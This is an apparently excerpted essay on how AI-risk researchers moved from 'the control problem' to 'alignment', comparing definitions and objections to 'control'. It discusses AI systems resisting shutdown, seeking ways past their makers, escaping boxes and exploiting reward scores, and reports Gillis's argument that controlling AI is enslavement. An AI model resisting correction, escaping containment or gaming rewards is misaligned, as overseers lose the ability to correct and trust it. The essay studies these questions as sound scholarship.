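Leike and colleagues did not argue for the word "alignment" or say that they preferred it to "control" because it applied to existing systems. They wrote as if the problem had always been called "the alignment problem", tracing it back to Asimov's laws of robotics and including Bostrom's 2014 book among the philosophical discussions of it. Readers who met the subject through this paper would not have learned that Bostrom had called it "the control problem".

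Leike and colleagues even returned to boxing, in a different form. Their list of specification problems includes "containment breach", in which an agent has an incentive to get around the measures that confine it. They asked how to train an agent without that incentive, whereas Bostrom would have asked how to confine it better.

### "Safety" as the general label

Both laboratories continued to use "safety" alongside "alignment". In 2018, Leike and colleagues still called the field "AI safety" and specification problems "safety problems". OpenAI's 2019 paper *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* uses the older term in its title.

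Later that year OpenAI applied the preference method to language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) called the method "reward learning" and described it as a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks". The abstract does not mention alignment, although the work was closely related to it and three of the co-authors, Christiano, Irving and Amodei, had written about it often in 2018.

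With 5,000 human comparisons, a model learned to continue a text in a positive or descriptive style. Models trained to write summaries needed 60,000 comparisons, and they learned to copy whole sentences from the original. The human judges rated these summaries highly, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the models were exploiting simple rules of thumb that the judges relied on, much as the boat had exploited its game's scoring system.

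OpenAI also used the word "safety" when it announced the preference experiment in 2017, calling its partners DeepMind's safety team. In a 2018 podcast interview, the host introduced Christiano as an OpenAI researcher working on "aligning artificial intelligence with human values", but Christiano described safety as the broader problem of everything that might go badly with AI. Leike later led a team at OpenAI with "alignment" in its name. The LessWrong user davidad mentioned Leike's title in a comment written after October 2020, so the comment does not show what the laboratories called their teams before 2020.

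### Whether machine learning explains the change

No author of these papers gave machine learning as a reason for choosing "alignment" over "control". In 2016, Amodei and colleagues came closest to making a general argument for a term based on machine learning, but the term they recommended was "accidents". As early as 2014, Russell wanted researchers to solve value alignment for relatively unintelligent systems, but he was describing the scope of the problem and did not contrast his term with Bostrom's.

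The dates also fit the argument poorly. MIRI adopted "aligned" in November 2014 for a programme that was mostly about the theory of ideal agents, about a year and a half before it announced its machine learning agenda. MIRI therefore probably did not choose the word because of how trained systems behave.

Safety research at the laboratories was about machine learning both before and after the change in terms. Leike, Martic and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, worked on both "AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) and "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018). In the later paper, they and their colleagues wrote that solving the agent alignment problem requires solving all the specification problems, and they cited the gridworlds paper for a description of those problems. "Agent alignment" was thus a new name for one of the two categories of safety problem in the 2017 paper. Machine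 learning was just as relevant in 2017, so it cannot explain why the new name appeared in 2018.

Machine learning more plausibly explains why "alignment" was easy to keep. Researchers could call a boat, a translation score or a language model misaligned without claiming that it was dangerous, and they could use the same word for a superintelligence. But "safety" was somewhat flexible in the same way, and the laboratories kept using it too.

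Personal influence better explains the timing, at least at OpenAI. Christiano co-wrote four of these papers, two before and two after he published his definition of alignment. He said he changed his own terms because other people disliked "the control problem" and because of the agreement in Bensinger's email thread.

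## What each definition counts as success

The researchers who adopted "alignment" never settled on one definition, so the same AI can be aligned by one definition and misaligned by another. Five cases bring out the differences:

- Boxed AI: an AI wants to harm people, but its makers have confined it and it does no harm.
- Harmful operator: an AI faithfully serves someone who wants to hurt other people.
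- Well-meant error: an AI is trying to help and makes a terrible mistake.
- Mistaken operator: an AI does what its operator wants, but he is wrong about his own values and would regret the result if he understood them better.
- Score exploiter: a weak game-playing agent collects points by a trick, like the boat that went in circles.

In the table, "yes" means the AI meets the definition or, in Bostrom's row, that its makers have solved the control problem. A question mark means the verdict depends on how one reads the definition, in which case the table follows the more natural reading. Most verdicts are inferences from the wording, because few of these writers discussed the cases directly.

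| Definition | Boxed AI | Harmful operator | Well-meant error | Mistaken operator | Score exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's control problem, 2014 | Yes? | Yes | No? | Yes? | Not covered |
| Russell's value alignment | No | Yes? | No? | No? | No |
| MIRI, 2014 | No | No | Yes? | No? | Not covered |
| MIRI, 2016 | No? | Yes? | No | No? | No? |
| Yudkowsky on Arbital | No? | No | No | No? | Not covered |
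| Christiano, 2018 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Not covered? |
| DeepMind, 2018 | No? | Yes | No | Yes? | No |

### Where the definitions disagree

The boxed AI is a success only by Bostrom's definition, which allows boxing. Even then it is a limited success, because the wording on page 127 requires the AI to realise its sponsor's goals, and an AI that sits in a box and does nothing has not realised them.

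On Arbital, Yudkowsky asked for good outcomes, so an AI that merely does no harm counts as a success only if the absence of harm is good enough. Nate Soares of MIRI would probably say it isn't. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* (2022), he complained that people take "AI safety" to mean that they win by building a "useless-but-safe AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can.) A box that let people get valuable work out of a hostile AI would be harder to judge.

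In MIRI's 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues allowed for some faults in an AI's goals. They described two approaches. Value specification means giving the system the right objective, and error tolerance means designing it to avoid large side effects and bad incentives even if the objective is slightly wrong. An AI that wants to harm its operators is much further from their interests than one with a slightly wrong objective.

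Christiano explicitly excluded boxing, so a hostile AI confined in a box would not count as aligned. But he did not say why an aligned AI would be trying to do what its operator wants. An EA Forum user later pointed out that the AI might share the operator's values or might only be working for a reward. Bostrom's AI that cooperates in return for secret number sequences could therefore be aligned in Christiano's sense for as long as it keeps receiving them, even if it is hostile.

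Another online commenter thought it odd to call an AI aligned if it wanted to murder everyone and held back only because it could not get away with it. Bensinger replied that many political alliances are like that.

The definitions divide differently over whether an AI that helps its operator do harm has succeeded. Bostrom, Christiano and DeepMind's researchers all required the AI to serve particular people, whether or not those people are good. Russell's value alignment can be read either way. The cooperative game has only one human, so a robot that helps her do harm has succeeded, but Russell's 2014 essay referred to the values of the human race, which the same robot would violate. MIRI's 2016 agenda is similarly ambiguous, since it was about the operators' interests but also mentioned risks to society.

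Christiano and DeepMind's researchers disagreed about whether an AI's well-meant errors count as misalignment. Leike and colleagues noted that a more capable agent may behave in a more aligned way, because it is better at avoiding unsafe states. Christiano wrote that greater knowledge makes an assistant better but not "more aligned". Teaching an AI to foresee side effects therefore improves its alignment by DeepMind's definition and its competence by Christiano's.

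In Russell's game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues traced misalignment to what the robot doesn't know about the human's reward. By this definition, a robot is misaligned if it buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, but buying the right oranges and then dropping them is a different problem.

How a definition treats the score exploiter depends mainly on whether it covers weak systems. Russell's and DeepMind's definitions do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the example of a vacuum robot that earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Bostrom, MIRI in 2014 and Yudkowsky on Arbital were all defining a problem about very capable machines. Christiano's definition may not apply to such a weak system either, since the boat had no model of its designers.

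Every verdict about the mistaken operator has a question mark because the case depends on what "goals", "interests", "values", "wants", "intentions" and "good" mean, and these are the vaguest words in the definitions. The case cannot arise in Russell's game, since the human knows her own reward. Outside the game, Russell thought that people do not fully know their preferences, so a robot that served a mistaken belief about them would presumably fail.

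### Wei Dai's objections

Christiano had written in his post that MIRI's 2014 definition was basically the same as his. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, disagreed when the site republished the post in late 2018. He argued that if an operator misunderstands their own values and asks for something harmful, an AI that complies is doing what the operator wants but is not pursuing a beneficial goal.

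Christiano replied that by "want" he meant an idealised kind of wanting that is hard to define, and that writing "truly wants" would only add emphasis. On that reading, an AI that complies with the request is aligned but mistaken if it thinks the request reflects what its operator truly wants, and is not aligned if it knows otherwise. Dai answered that most people take "want" to mean whatever someone currently thinks he wants, and he suggested using adjectives to distinguish the meanings. Dai had the stronger argument, because although the post warned that "what H wants" needed clarifying, its example of the apples and oranges does not clarify it. The operator in that example knows what he prefers, and only the assistant is wrong.

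Dai's larger objection was about priorities. Another participant, the AI researcher Rohin Shah, had divided the work of making AI beneficial into motivation (what an AI tries to do) and competence (how well it does it). Christiano's "alignment" covered only motivation. Dai feared that this definition would make everything under competence seem less urgent, including helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. He wrote that even using the word in Christiano's sense felt like agreeing with Christiano's priorities.

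He gave several examples of how well-meaning AI systems could damage human values by accident:

- They could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up.
- They could invent pleasures that people cannot resist, such as stronger versions of addictive video games.
- While looking for ways to improve the world, they could find options that people approve of only because human judgement fails in unfamiliar situations.
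- They could produce philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

Shah thought that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Dai agreed that realising this was easy but thought that helping was much harder. He also questioned whether an AI could recognise a high-impact action without already knowing what matters. For example, someone who cares only about preventing suffering might think that the most important task is to stop humanity from settling space, and that spending resources on anything else could be an irreversible mistake. An AI that is very unsure about human values would have to take many such views seriously, and almost any action might then look forbidden.

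This is a strong reply to Shah's plan, but it does not show that the problem belongs under "alignment". Christiano agreed the problem was real and said he would support work on it, but wanted it to have a separate name. He argued that society's values would change with or without AI, and that people might be unhappy with the changes either way. He also said his own definition had not dropped the protection of people's values from manipulation, because none of the definitions Bensinger had proposed in their emails had included it.

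Christiano had taken back his post's remark about which problems were urgent, and he defended his priorities with rough numbers instead. He put the chance that AI would be "solidly superhuman" within 20 years (he wrote "subjective years") at more than one in three, and guessed that in those cases misalignment would destroy about 20% of the value of the future. One third of 20% is nearly 7%, or about 0.3% for each of the 20 years. He guessed that work on how society's values develop might be a tenth as cost-effective. With these figures he answered Dai's charge that the definition was being used in place of an argument, but they are guesses, and he suggested that somebody try a similar calculation for changes in values.

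### Christiano's objection to the broad definition

Dai preferred Arbital's definition because it assumes very little about which problems will turn out to matter. Christiano saw this as its flaw. He asked whether the definition included making an AI better at predicting the world, since an AI that predicts well should achieve better outcomes. Dai said it did, at least for predictions where a mistake could threaten humanity's survival. Christiano considered a definition that could not separate alignment from capabilities a "non-starter".

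He returned to the subject around 2023 with more examples. If alignment is whatever makes the outcome good, it includes research on AI ethics, work on sharing AI's benefits fairly, and any improvement in capabilities that happens to help. It even includes making an AI better at politics so that it does not start a war by accident. He added that people who accept such a definition cannot complain when others stretch the word.

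Dai had proposed limiting the scope to problems that AI makes much worse and problems that better AI design could help solve. This excludes many problems, but an ordinary improvement in prediction could still qualify.

Christiano had limited a broad definition in another way in his own notice about research funding. He restricted the money to work that helps alignment more than it helps AI in general, and that addresses the risk of AI having irreversible, unintended effects on society. So a broad definition can work if its user adds restrictions, but a reader who sees only the word "alignment" will not know what they are.

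Bensinger defended the broad sense for a different reason. He argued that a narrow goal such as good motives is only a stand-in for a good outcome and might turn out to be surprisingly irrelevant. Researchers might also neglect a useful technique because it did not fit their definition. His argument is a good reason to have a name for the whole aim, but it does not show that the name has to be "alignment".

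Dai and Christiano nearly agreed on separate terms for the narrow and broad senses of "alignment". Dai asked whether Christiano would accept "AI motivation", Shah's suggestion, for the narrow sense. Christiano refused, arguing that when people split a term in two, the old word should keep its most common meaning, and he believed that most uses of "alignment" were narrow. He also thought that "motivation" would make machines sound too human. He suggested "beneficial AI" for the broad sense instead, and Dai said this seemed best if everyone could agree to switch. Christiano doubted that MIRI would like it.

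### Bensinger's three senses

By the time Bensinger wrote his longer account of MIRI's terminology, he no longer expected everyone to agree on one meaning. He was replying to *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, in which a LessWrong user called Roko proposed replacing "alignment" with two words. "Aimability" meant getting an AI to do what its owner intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft" meant choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. Respondents to Roko's Twitter polls split fairly evenly over which of these "alignment" meant, though a poll of one person's followers is weak evidence about anyone else.

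Bensinger listed three overlapping meanings:

- Intent alignment is getting an AI to try to do what it thinks the user wants.
- "Strawberry problem" alignment is getting an AI to carry out a few very difficult, concrete tasks safely and reliably, in order to end the period in which AI could destroy the world.
- CEV-style alignment is getting an AI to work out fully how to make the future good, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

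Roko's "aimability" covers both intent alignment and the strawberry problem, but Bensinger separated them because an AI with excellent intentions could still fail the strawberry test by causing something disruptive. He accepted that people could use the second kind of alignment to do harm. But he reported that Yudkowsky worried about defining the whole subject as serving a particular person, because idealistic young researchers might conclude that alignment meant making AI useful to powerful people, and that anyone who wanted AI to be good for the world should work on something else.

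One reader objected that an AI able to end the danger by completing a few tasks sounded like a "superintelligent weapon system". Bensinger replied that the plans he usually considered did not involve using force on anyone. He had in mind using AI to develop computer emulations of human brains, which could then help to build a fully aligned AI. The strawberry sense was meant to serve this plan and was still in use, but Bensinger said that he no longer favoured the plan and preferred international agreements to ban dangerous technology.

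Elsewhere Bensinger used a simpler division between "intent alignment" and "outcome alignment". Another commenter noticed that this combines two questions. One is whether an AI must achieve its target or only intend it. The other is whether that target is what the person wants it to do or the person's true goals. Christiano's definition, at least in its ordinary reading, requires an AI to intend what the person wants, and Arbital's requires it to achieve what is truly good. DeepMind's requires an AI to achieve what the person wants, so neither of Bensinger's labels clearly fits it.

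### Krueger's distinction

David Krueger, second author of DeepMind's 2018 paper, argued that none of these definitions should be used as a name for preventing human extinction. He and Andrew Critch had already called that aim "existential safety" in a 2020 paper. That October, the blog post *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* praised Critch for distinguishing existential safety from safety in general, and "delegation" from "alignment".

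In early 2023 Krueger wrote that people used "alignment" to mean getting AI to do what they want, getting it to try to do what they want, or the whole effort to prevent extinction. He wanted to keep only the second meaning. He thought the first was too broad because most AI researchers could claim to be working on that. That first definition is very close to the one in the paper he had co-written in 2018.

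Krueger gave several reasons to separate intent alignment from existential safety. A moderate improvement in alignment might mainly increase the demand for AI. Even perfect alignment might not be enough, because people who suddenly had vastly greater powers could destroy the world. Governments can also reduce the danger through regulation and agreements, and researchers can develop better ways to check whether an AI is trustworthy. Anyone who equates alignment with existential safety will tend to overlook these methods.

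Dai replied that the broad meaning was older and that the discussion was taking place on a site called the AI Alignment Forum. He blamed Christiano's 2018 post for most of the confusion and wanted everyone to return to the earlier definition. Christiano answered that MIRI had often used the narrow sense too, and that almost every problem people discussed under "alignment" was about intent. Another participant sympathised with Krueger but warned that people would shorten "AI existential safety" to "AI safety", which many associated with self-driving cars.

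Dai's reply does not answer Krueger's main point. Even if "alignment" originally had a broad meaning, a reader who now takes it to mean good intentions may still assume that good intentions are enough.

### Definitions in 2025 and 2026

Arbital's definition remains almost unchanged on LessWrong, where an editor last updated the page in February 2025. Newer writers tend to begin by acknowledging that "alignment" has several meanings. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a 2026 essay evidently by Krueger, attributes some of the confusion to the success of language models. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, could translate "apple" into French if the user first listed other fruits with their translations, but it did not follow plain instructions. Training it to follow them made the ability useful. Researchers then began to call this training "alignment", and the word came to mean little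 more than getting a language model to do what they wanted.

The essay adds the problem of "assurance", meaning how anyone can tell whether an AI is aligned. A company that calls its model aligned may mean only that the model seems aligned to its own staff. The essay also argues that aligned AI could serve companies that care about profit but not people, a version of the harmful operator in which no individual has to be malicious.

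The essay on confusing terminology defines alignment inconsistently. In one place it says alignment is "only about what the AI wants", and in another that intent alignment means the AI behaves as intended. An AI that meant well but made a mistake would meet the first definition but not the second. Christiano and DeepMind had the same disagreement in 2018.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith chose a definition based on results in the opening essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He was concerned only with superintelligence. People fail on the alignment problem, he wrote, if they suffer a "loss of control", in which AI systems seek power that neither their users nor their designers intended them to seek, and end up running the world. To solve it, they have to meet four conditions:

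- Safety: they avoid a loss of control.
- Benefits: they gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as curing diseases.
- Creation: they build superintelligent AI agents.
- Elicitation: they can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

Carlsmith distinguished solving the problem from two other ways of not failing. People "avoid" the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and "handle" it if they build them but can use them safely only for limited tasks or under severe restrictions. This distinction describes the boxed AI better than a simple yes or no does, because people who keep a hostile superintelligence in a box have handled the problem without solving it.

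He deliberately left the AI's motives out of the definition. It is met if people can safely get an AI's help, whether they limit what it can do, shape what it wants, or both. In this respect he was closer to Bostrom in 2014 than to Christiano in 2018.

An AI that helps a harmful operator has not gone "rogue" in Carlsmith's sense. In one of his examples, a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and the AI tries to do so. The result may be as bad as a loss of control, but the AI is doing what its makers intended. An AI that causes an accident while trying to help has not gone rogue either, unless it also seeks power that nobody meant it to have. When an operator is mistaken, Carlsmith does not require what he calls "complete alignment", in which an AI fully shares the values that people would endorse after ideal reflection.

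Carlsmith also dropped the demand, made by both Christiano and DeepMind's researchers, for methods that keep working at little or no extra cost as AI improves. He thought people need only reach the first superintelligent systems safely, and could then ask those systems for help with the next ones. A weakness of his definition is that one project could solve the problem when it was already too late to stop another project's AI. Carlsmith accepted this because he wanted to separate the technical question from the question of what people do with the answer.

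He was uneasy about his own standard for another reason. If AI systems can be wronged, he wrote, nearly all the methods of keeping them safe raise serious moral questions, and some kinds of human control over them could be unjust. The seven definitions in the table barely address this, although MIRI's revised agenda mentioned the interests of sentient machines in a footnote.

Carlsmith was not sure that "safety" was the right name for avoiding a loss of control. In a footnote, he credited Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, with suggesting that "control" might be better. Carlsmith hesitated to adopt it because some people now used "control" more narrowly, to mean making sure that an AI has no opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

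## Two objections to the word "control"

Carlsmith's reason for avoiding "control" was recent. The people who had turned away from "the control problem" a decade earlier had different reasons. They thought the word sounded adversarial and directed effort towards containing an AI, when researchers should be designing a better one.

Yudkowsky objected to the tone of "control problem" in his Arbital article on AI alignment. He compared alignment to pointing a rocket, and wrote that "control problem" could sound as if "the rocket is already pointed in a bad direction" and somebody had to wrestle with it.

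An earlier version of the article lacks the rocket, so Yudkowsky probably added it between March 2015 and January 2017. The passage is good evidence of what he thought of the word in those years, but weaker evidence of why MIRI had passed over it in 2014. In the Google talk that the Future of Life Institute republished in 2017, Soares similarly described MIRI's work as learning how to point advanced AI in useful directions.

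"Adversarial" can mean several things here. An engineer may mean that an AI people have to fight is badly designed. Someone explaining the research to outsiders may mean that the word "control" makes it sound hostile. A moral critic may mean that controlling a mind is coercion. Different people made these complaints, and they started from different premises.

### The "adversarial attitude" in 2001

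Yudkowsky had criticised this way of thinking in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), 13 years before Bostrom's book. He complained that people take an "adversarial attitude" towards AI, and worry about it as they would about a human they suspected of planning a rebellion. They imagine piling up safeguards against things that could happen only long after the AI had started to go wrong. He thought it would be too late by then: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

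He traced the attitude to human evolution. For millions of years, tribal politics helped decide who got food and the best mates, so people evolved to notice exploitation, resent it and try to replace the chief. These instincts are complicated and would not arise in a computer program by accident. Without them, he wrote, an AI would be as likely to develop a bias towards some tadpole in a puddle as towards itself, though he added that a malfunctioning AI is more likely to start valuing something inside itself, such as an internal indicator of success, than a tadpole.

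Yudkowsky also blamed old stories about wishes. In some, a djinn resents its master and grants the wish in a way that fits the words but ruins the wisher. In others, a golem fails to understand and digs a ditch ten miles long. He pictured the possible interpretations of a wish as a region, with the intended ones at the centre and the merely literal ones at the edge. The djinn's own desires push it towards the edge, while the golem lands at a random point.

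People who think of AI this way try to phrase the wish more carefully, adding more and more special clauses. Yudkowsky pointed out that a person who decides to cross a street doesn't worry about accidentally paving it over. The decision is her own, so there is no gap between what she asked for and what she meant. He wanted an AI's helpful wishes to arise within the AI in the same way: "Building a Friendly AI is an act of creation, not persuasion or control."

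That sentence contains the word "control", but in 2001 Yudkowsky was criticising an attitude, not a name for a field. His argument is also stronger against the fear of a resentful machine than against the fear of a machine with a mistaken goal. A machine that resents nobody can still resist a shutdown, because it cannot achieve its goal once it is off. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI whose Friendliness had failed might do things people would consider hostile, but denied that it would do them out of anger.

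### An AI that people have to fight

The engineering version of the complaint appears in Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, which proposes a rule for designing advanced AI: "By design, the human operators and the AGI should never come into conflict." The page is undated, but the principle was already on the list in Yudkowsky's alignment article by January 2017. The reasoning behind it runs as follows:

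1. Everything an AI does follows from code that people wrote, including any changes the AI makes to its own code.
2. If an AI is looking for a way past its makers, it is running a search that they set going.
3. They cannot be confident that the search will fail, because it may cover strategies they have not imagined.
4. Even if it does fail, they have wasted computing power and taken a needless risk.
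5. They should therefore build an AI that never starts the search.

If an AI has an off switch, its makers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only later how to guard it. If they don't want the AI to use the internet, they should try to build one that wouldn't use it even if it had access. According to Arbital, starting with the safeguards instead is like building a toaster with one part that heats the bread and a tiny refrigerator that cools it down again.

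Escape routes that nobody has identified are more worrying than known ones, such as sending radio signals or persuading a gatekeeper, which designers can at least try to block.

The principle still allows containment as a fallback. Nuclear power stations have concrete shells in case the core melts down, although nobody expects it to. The makers of an AI should likewise keep it off the internet during development, but design it as though it might get access at any time. If it did try to escape, they should be very surprised and look for the assumption that had failed.

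By this standard, "the control problem" is a poor name because it describes a struggle good engineers would never get into. The design advice is sensible, but the first premise is less helpful than it looks, because people who train an AI by machine learning choose the training procedure, and the training then produces most of the computations. They may be responsible for a hostile search without knowing it exists, so they can't simply decide not to run it.

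Nor does anyone know how to follow the rule. A shutdown button, like the suspend button in Yudkowsky's Stanford talk, shows why. The AI would have to want the button to exist and to reflect its operators' decisions, without wanting to influence those decisions. It would also have to want an orderly suspension after somebody pressed the button, and nothing else. Arbital describes how the obvious patches fail:

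- If the AI wants the button to exist, it may try to stop people from pressing it.
- If it wants them to press the button whenever they choose, it may try to stop them from choosing to.
- If it wants to shut down after the press, it may first create a second agent to finish its task.
- If its designers try to keep it from thinking about the button, it may find the button anyway, because an accurate model of the world contains one.

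All four failures arise because an AI cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. A search for ways to fetch coffee will include ways to stay switched on, unless somebody works out how to separate the two. Arbital calls separating them "a major open problem".

If nearly any goal gives a capable AI a reason to resist its operators, the case against the name "the control problem" is weaker, because conflict is what happens unless somebody prevents it. The work then begins with a system already headed the wrong way. The non-adversarial principle describes what a good solution would look like, so a person can accept it and still call the difficulty "the control problem".

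### How the word sounds to other people

Yudkowsky said that "control problem" can sound adversarial, which is most naturally read as a remark about communication. On this reading, the objection is that "control" makes people picture a hostile machine, which either puts them off the research or gives them the wrong idea of it.

In a LessWrong discussion of names for MIRI's research, a commenter objected that "control" implies holding back a process that would otherwise be hostile. In 2018, Christiano mentioned that people disliked "the control problem" and linked to a comment by Bensinger, but did not repeat its reasons. Elsewhere he quoted a message from Bensinger about keeping the focus on engineering, so Bensinger may have objected to something other than the implication of hostility.

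All of these people were already interested in the subject, and most were at MIRI or discussed its work regularly. Nobody seems to have checked how "control" sounded to the people a better name was supposed to reach, machine learning researchers and members of the public.

A later comment on a post about names suggests that the best term depends on the audience. The post was *Branding*, whose full title mentions three reasons for preferring "AGI safety" to "AI alignment". The commenter liked "safety" best as a general term, but said that some leaders hear it as a call to ban a technology, when the speaker means something more like handling a firearm safely. The commenter proposed saying "control" to those leaders instead. The firearm example is awkward because "gun control" usually means restricting guns, but the commenter evidently expected "control" to sound more practical and less threatening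 than "safety".

"Alignment" avoids sounding hostile to machines, but it has also put some people off because it can sound indifferent to everyone except humans. *Don't Call It AI Alignment*, an EA Forum post that appeared after 2020, objects that an AI aligned with today's human values need not care about beings those values overlook. One commenter replied that most of the field disagreed and that the post had missed some complications.

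### Control as coercion

The moral objection is the least connected to MIRI. It holds that a superintelligence might be a mind with its own interests. Restraining or reshaping it for other people's benefit would then be coercion, and the term "the control problem" implies that this is the aim.

William Gillis, an anarchist writer, made this complaint in a December 2018 review of *Superintelligence*. Gillis (2018) wrote that Bostrom and most others working on the "AI Control Problem" do "see it as a control problem". Gillis thought it belonged "in the context of youth liberation". He argued that parents shape and condition their children while the parents are still strong enough to do so, and that the people working on AI were planning the same for a mind cleverer than their own: "Those who want to enslave her have already started working." The review also appeared on Gillis's own site in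 September 2019 as *No, no, no. What if we’re not doomed that way?*

Gillis complained that writers on AI risk mention the ethics of control "almost as an afterthought". One reason, he acknowledged, is that an algorithm that fills the world with paperclips might be very good at searching for plans without having any experiences, in which case it would have no freedom to lose. But he thought some people in the field also avoided the question because an honest discussion of values would split an alliance between altruists and people who only wanted power.

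He also doubted that control was necessary. He argued that human brains are so complicated that even a superintelligence could predict people only approximately, and that it would need to keep its plans secret or risk a nuclear attack. People are far more intelligent than wasps and still run away from them. He preferred to give everyone incentives to share their advances, and to impose "severe sanctions" on anything that looked like an attempt to gain uncontested power. He called this a "tripwire" approach, although Bostrom used the word for tests that shut an AI down. Sanctions are also a form of control, though they would fall mostly on the people and organisations around the AI.

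The comparison with children is the weakest part of the case. A child has inclinations before her parents try to change them, while an AI may have no goals at all until its makers give it some. In 2001 Yudkowsky drew much the same distinction between creating a will and trying to "coerce, cajole, or persuade" another person. His reason was that people can't reliably make someone else interpret a wish as they meant it, so he was worried about reliability and not about the AI's rights. Creating a mind that wants to serve may still be wrong, but it is a different wrong from breaking the will of an existing mind.

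Gillis did not recommend saying "alignment" instead, and his argument gives no reason to, since he objected to "brainwashing" a superintelligence as well as enslaving it. If shaping a mind's values is brainwashing, then aligning those values is at least as bad as building a better box to contain it. A reader of *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, an EA Forum post based on Soares's 2017 talk, raised this worry about alignment directly. The reader wrote that if AI systems will be mindless, then of course people should build them to serve humans. But if they will be conscious and matter morally as people do, it is far from clear that it would be a nightmare for them to gradually replace humans. The reply to this comment was that it raised a separate issue.

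Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Christiano did not mention the coercion of machines when they explained why they preferred "alignment". Between 2015 and 2019 the moral objection came from an outside critic who disliked the whole project, so it probably did not contribute to the change of name.

### The word and containment

The second objection is about where research effort goes. The word "control" suggests locks and guards, so researchers who use it may neglect the design of the AI itself. The argument needs four steps:

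1. People cannot reliably contain a system far more capable than they are, and strict enough containment makes the system useless.
2. An AI with well-chosen goals does not need containing.
3. The word "control" steers researchers towards containment.
4. The field should therefore have a name that points towards design.

MIRI's writers supplied the first two steps of the argument but do not seem to have set out the whole of it in one place. In the 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues wrote that a safety method is "unsatisfactory in the long term" if it depends on a system not knowing some fact it could discover, or not thinking of a particular strategy. They wanted methods that would still work on much more capable systems, and guarantees as strict as one that the system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

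*The tree of AI alignment on Arbital* lists the underlying worry as "strong cognitive uncontainability", the idea that an advanced agent can win in ways that people cannot understand in advance. It also describes a safe but useless AI that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. Such an AI has little opportunity to manipulate anyone, but according to the entry, "we can't see how to use that capability to save the world".

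This objection is persuasive for systems vastly more capable than people. But a system that is only somewhat better than people, or better at only some tasks, might do useful work under restrictions that would not hold a superintelligence. Carlsmith later allowed for such cases when he distinguished handling the alignment problem from solving it. In 2016 nobody could reliably give an advanced AI the right goals either, so it might have been reasonable to combine that approach with control.

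#### The comparison with bridges

Yudkowsky's remark that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" best supports the second step. He likewise denied that the work divides into building an advanced AI and then "somehow causing that AI to produce good outcomes". If an engineer built the AI correctly, a controller would have nothing left to do.

Yudkowsky used the bridge analogy against the term "AI safety" and the rocket analogy against "control problem". The bridge analogy also works against "control" if control means something that people add to a finished machine. It is less convincing as a description of AI. A bridge that cannot stand is useless, so every bridge builder has a reason to make it stand. But a very capable AI with bad goals is possible, and its makers may find it useful for years before it does any harm. MIRI was worried because people could make an AI capable without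 giving it good goals. Yudkowsky's claim is best read as advice about how people building AI ought to work.

Arbital's comparison to a nuclear power station is better, and it gives containment a larger role. The station's designers want a core that does not melt down, but they also build a containment shell in case they have made a mistake. Similarly, well-chosen goals would make a box unnecessary only if the people outside it knew the goals were well chosen.

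An AI fails Arbital's "omnipotence test" if it would cause a disaster on suddenly becoming all-knowing and all-powerful. Only its weakness protects people from such an AI. The test helps people think about a design, but nobody can run it on a real machine. Until there is a test that people can run, they need some protection in case an AI's goals are wrong.

#### Whether the word steered anyone

The third step is the only one about language, and it has the least evidence. A researcher who took the term "control problem" from Bostrom's book would have learned that it covered motivation selection as well as capability control, and that containment was only a temporary measure.

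Christiano did take the word from there, but it did not lead him to containment. In *Scalable AI control* he wrote that researchers should not be satisfied with "control techniques that will eventually break down". This is very close to what Taylor and colleagues wrote about methods that depend on a system's ignorance, and they cited Christiano's 2015 work in the same passage. One of MIRI's main arguments against relying on containment, published under the name "alignment", therefore drew on a researcher who was calling his subject "AI control".

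Bensinger at least sometimes counted boxing as part of MIRI's alignment problem, so the new term did not exclude containment either. If MIRI changed the name because "control" led people to focus on boxing, it would be odd to keep boxing in the definition.

Arbital's categories also don't match Bostrom's. The *Non-adversarial principle* links to a page that distinguishes "directing" an AI towards the right action, "limiting" it so that it does not think about a dangerous subject, and "opposing" it when it tries to act. The page describes the first two as preferable. But designers who keep an AI from thinking about human psychology, for example, are restricting its abilities, much as Bostrom proposed under stunting. Some capability control is therefore not adversarial, and wanting to avoid fighting an AI is no reason to give it up.

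Christiano and the staff of MIRI had read Bostrom carefully, but a newcomer who had seen only the phrase "control problem" might well have thought of locks. The LessWrong commenter who associated "control" with a hostile process reacted this way. Gillis had read the book and understood that the control problem included shaping a machine's values, and he disliked it partly for that reason.

#### A new name or a narrower subject

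Even if all of this were right, it would show only that researchers should spend more time on an AI's goals and less on confining it ("boxing"). Bostrom made that claim while using the word "control". Excluding boxing from the subject would require a further reason, and anyone who had one would need a name for the narrower concept.

Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment leaves out secure boxes, so the containment objection fits his usage better than MIRI's. However, he did not give that objection as his reason for changing terms.

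Later writers narrowed "control" as well. A textbook chapter from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, cites Christiano's post for the view that alignment prevents an AI's preferences from diverging "by design", while control deals with the consequences "after the fact". Its examples of control are physical or virtual constraints, monitoring and a kill switch. The chapter cites work from 2024, so it dates from that year or later. Christiano had treated alignment as part of the control problem, whereas the textbook treats the two as separate. "Control" now often means containment, as the objection claimed, but this may be partly because people had begun using "alignment" for the rest of what "control" once meant.

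### The case for "control"

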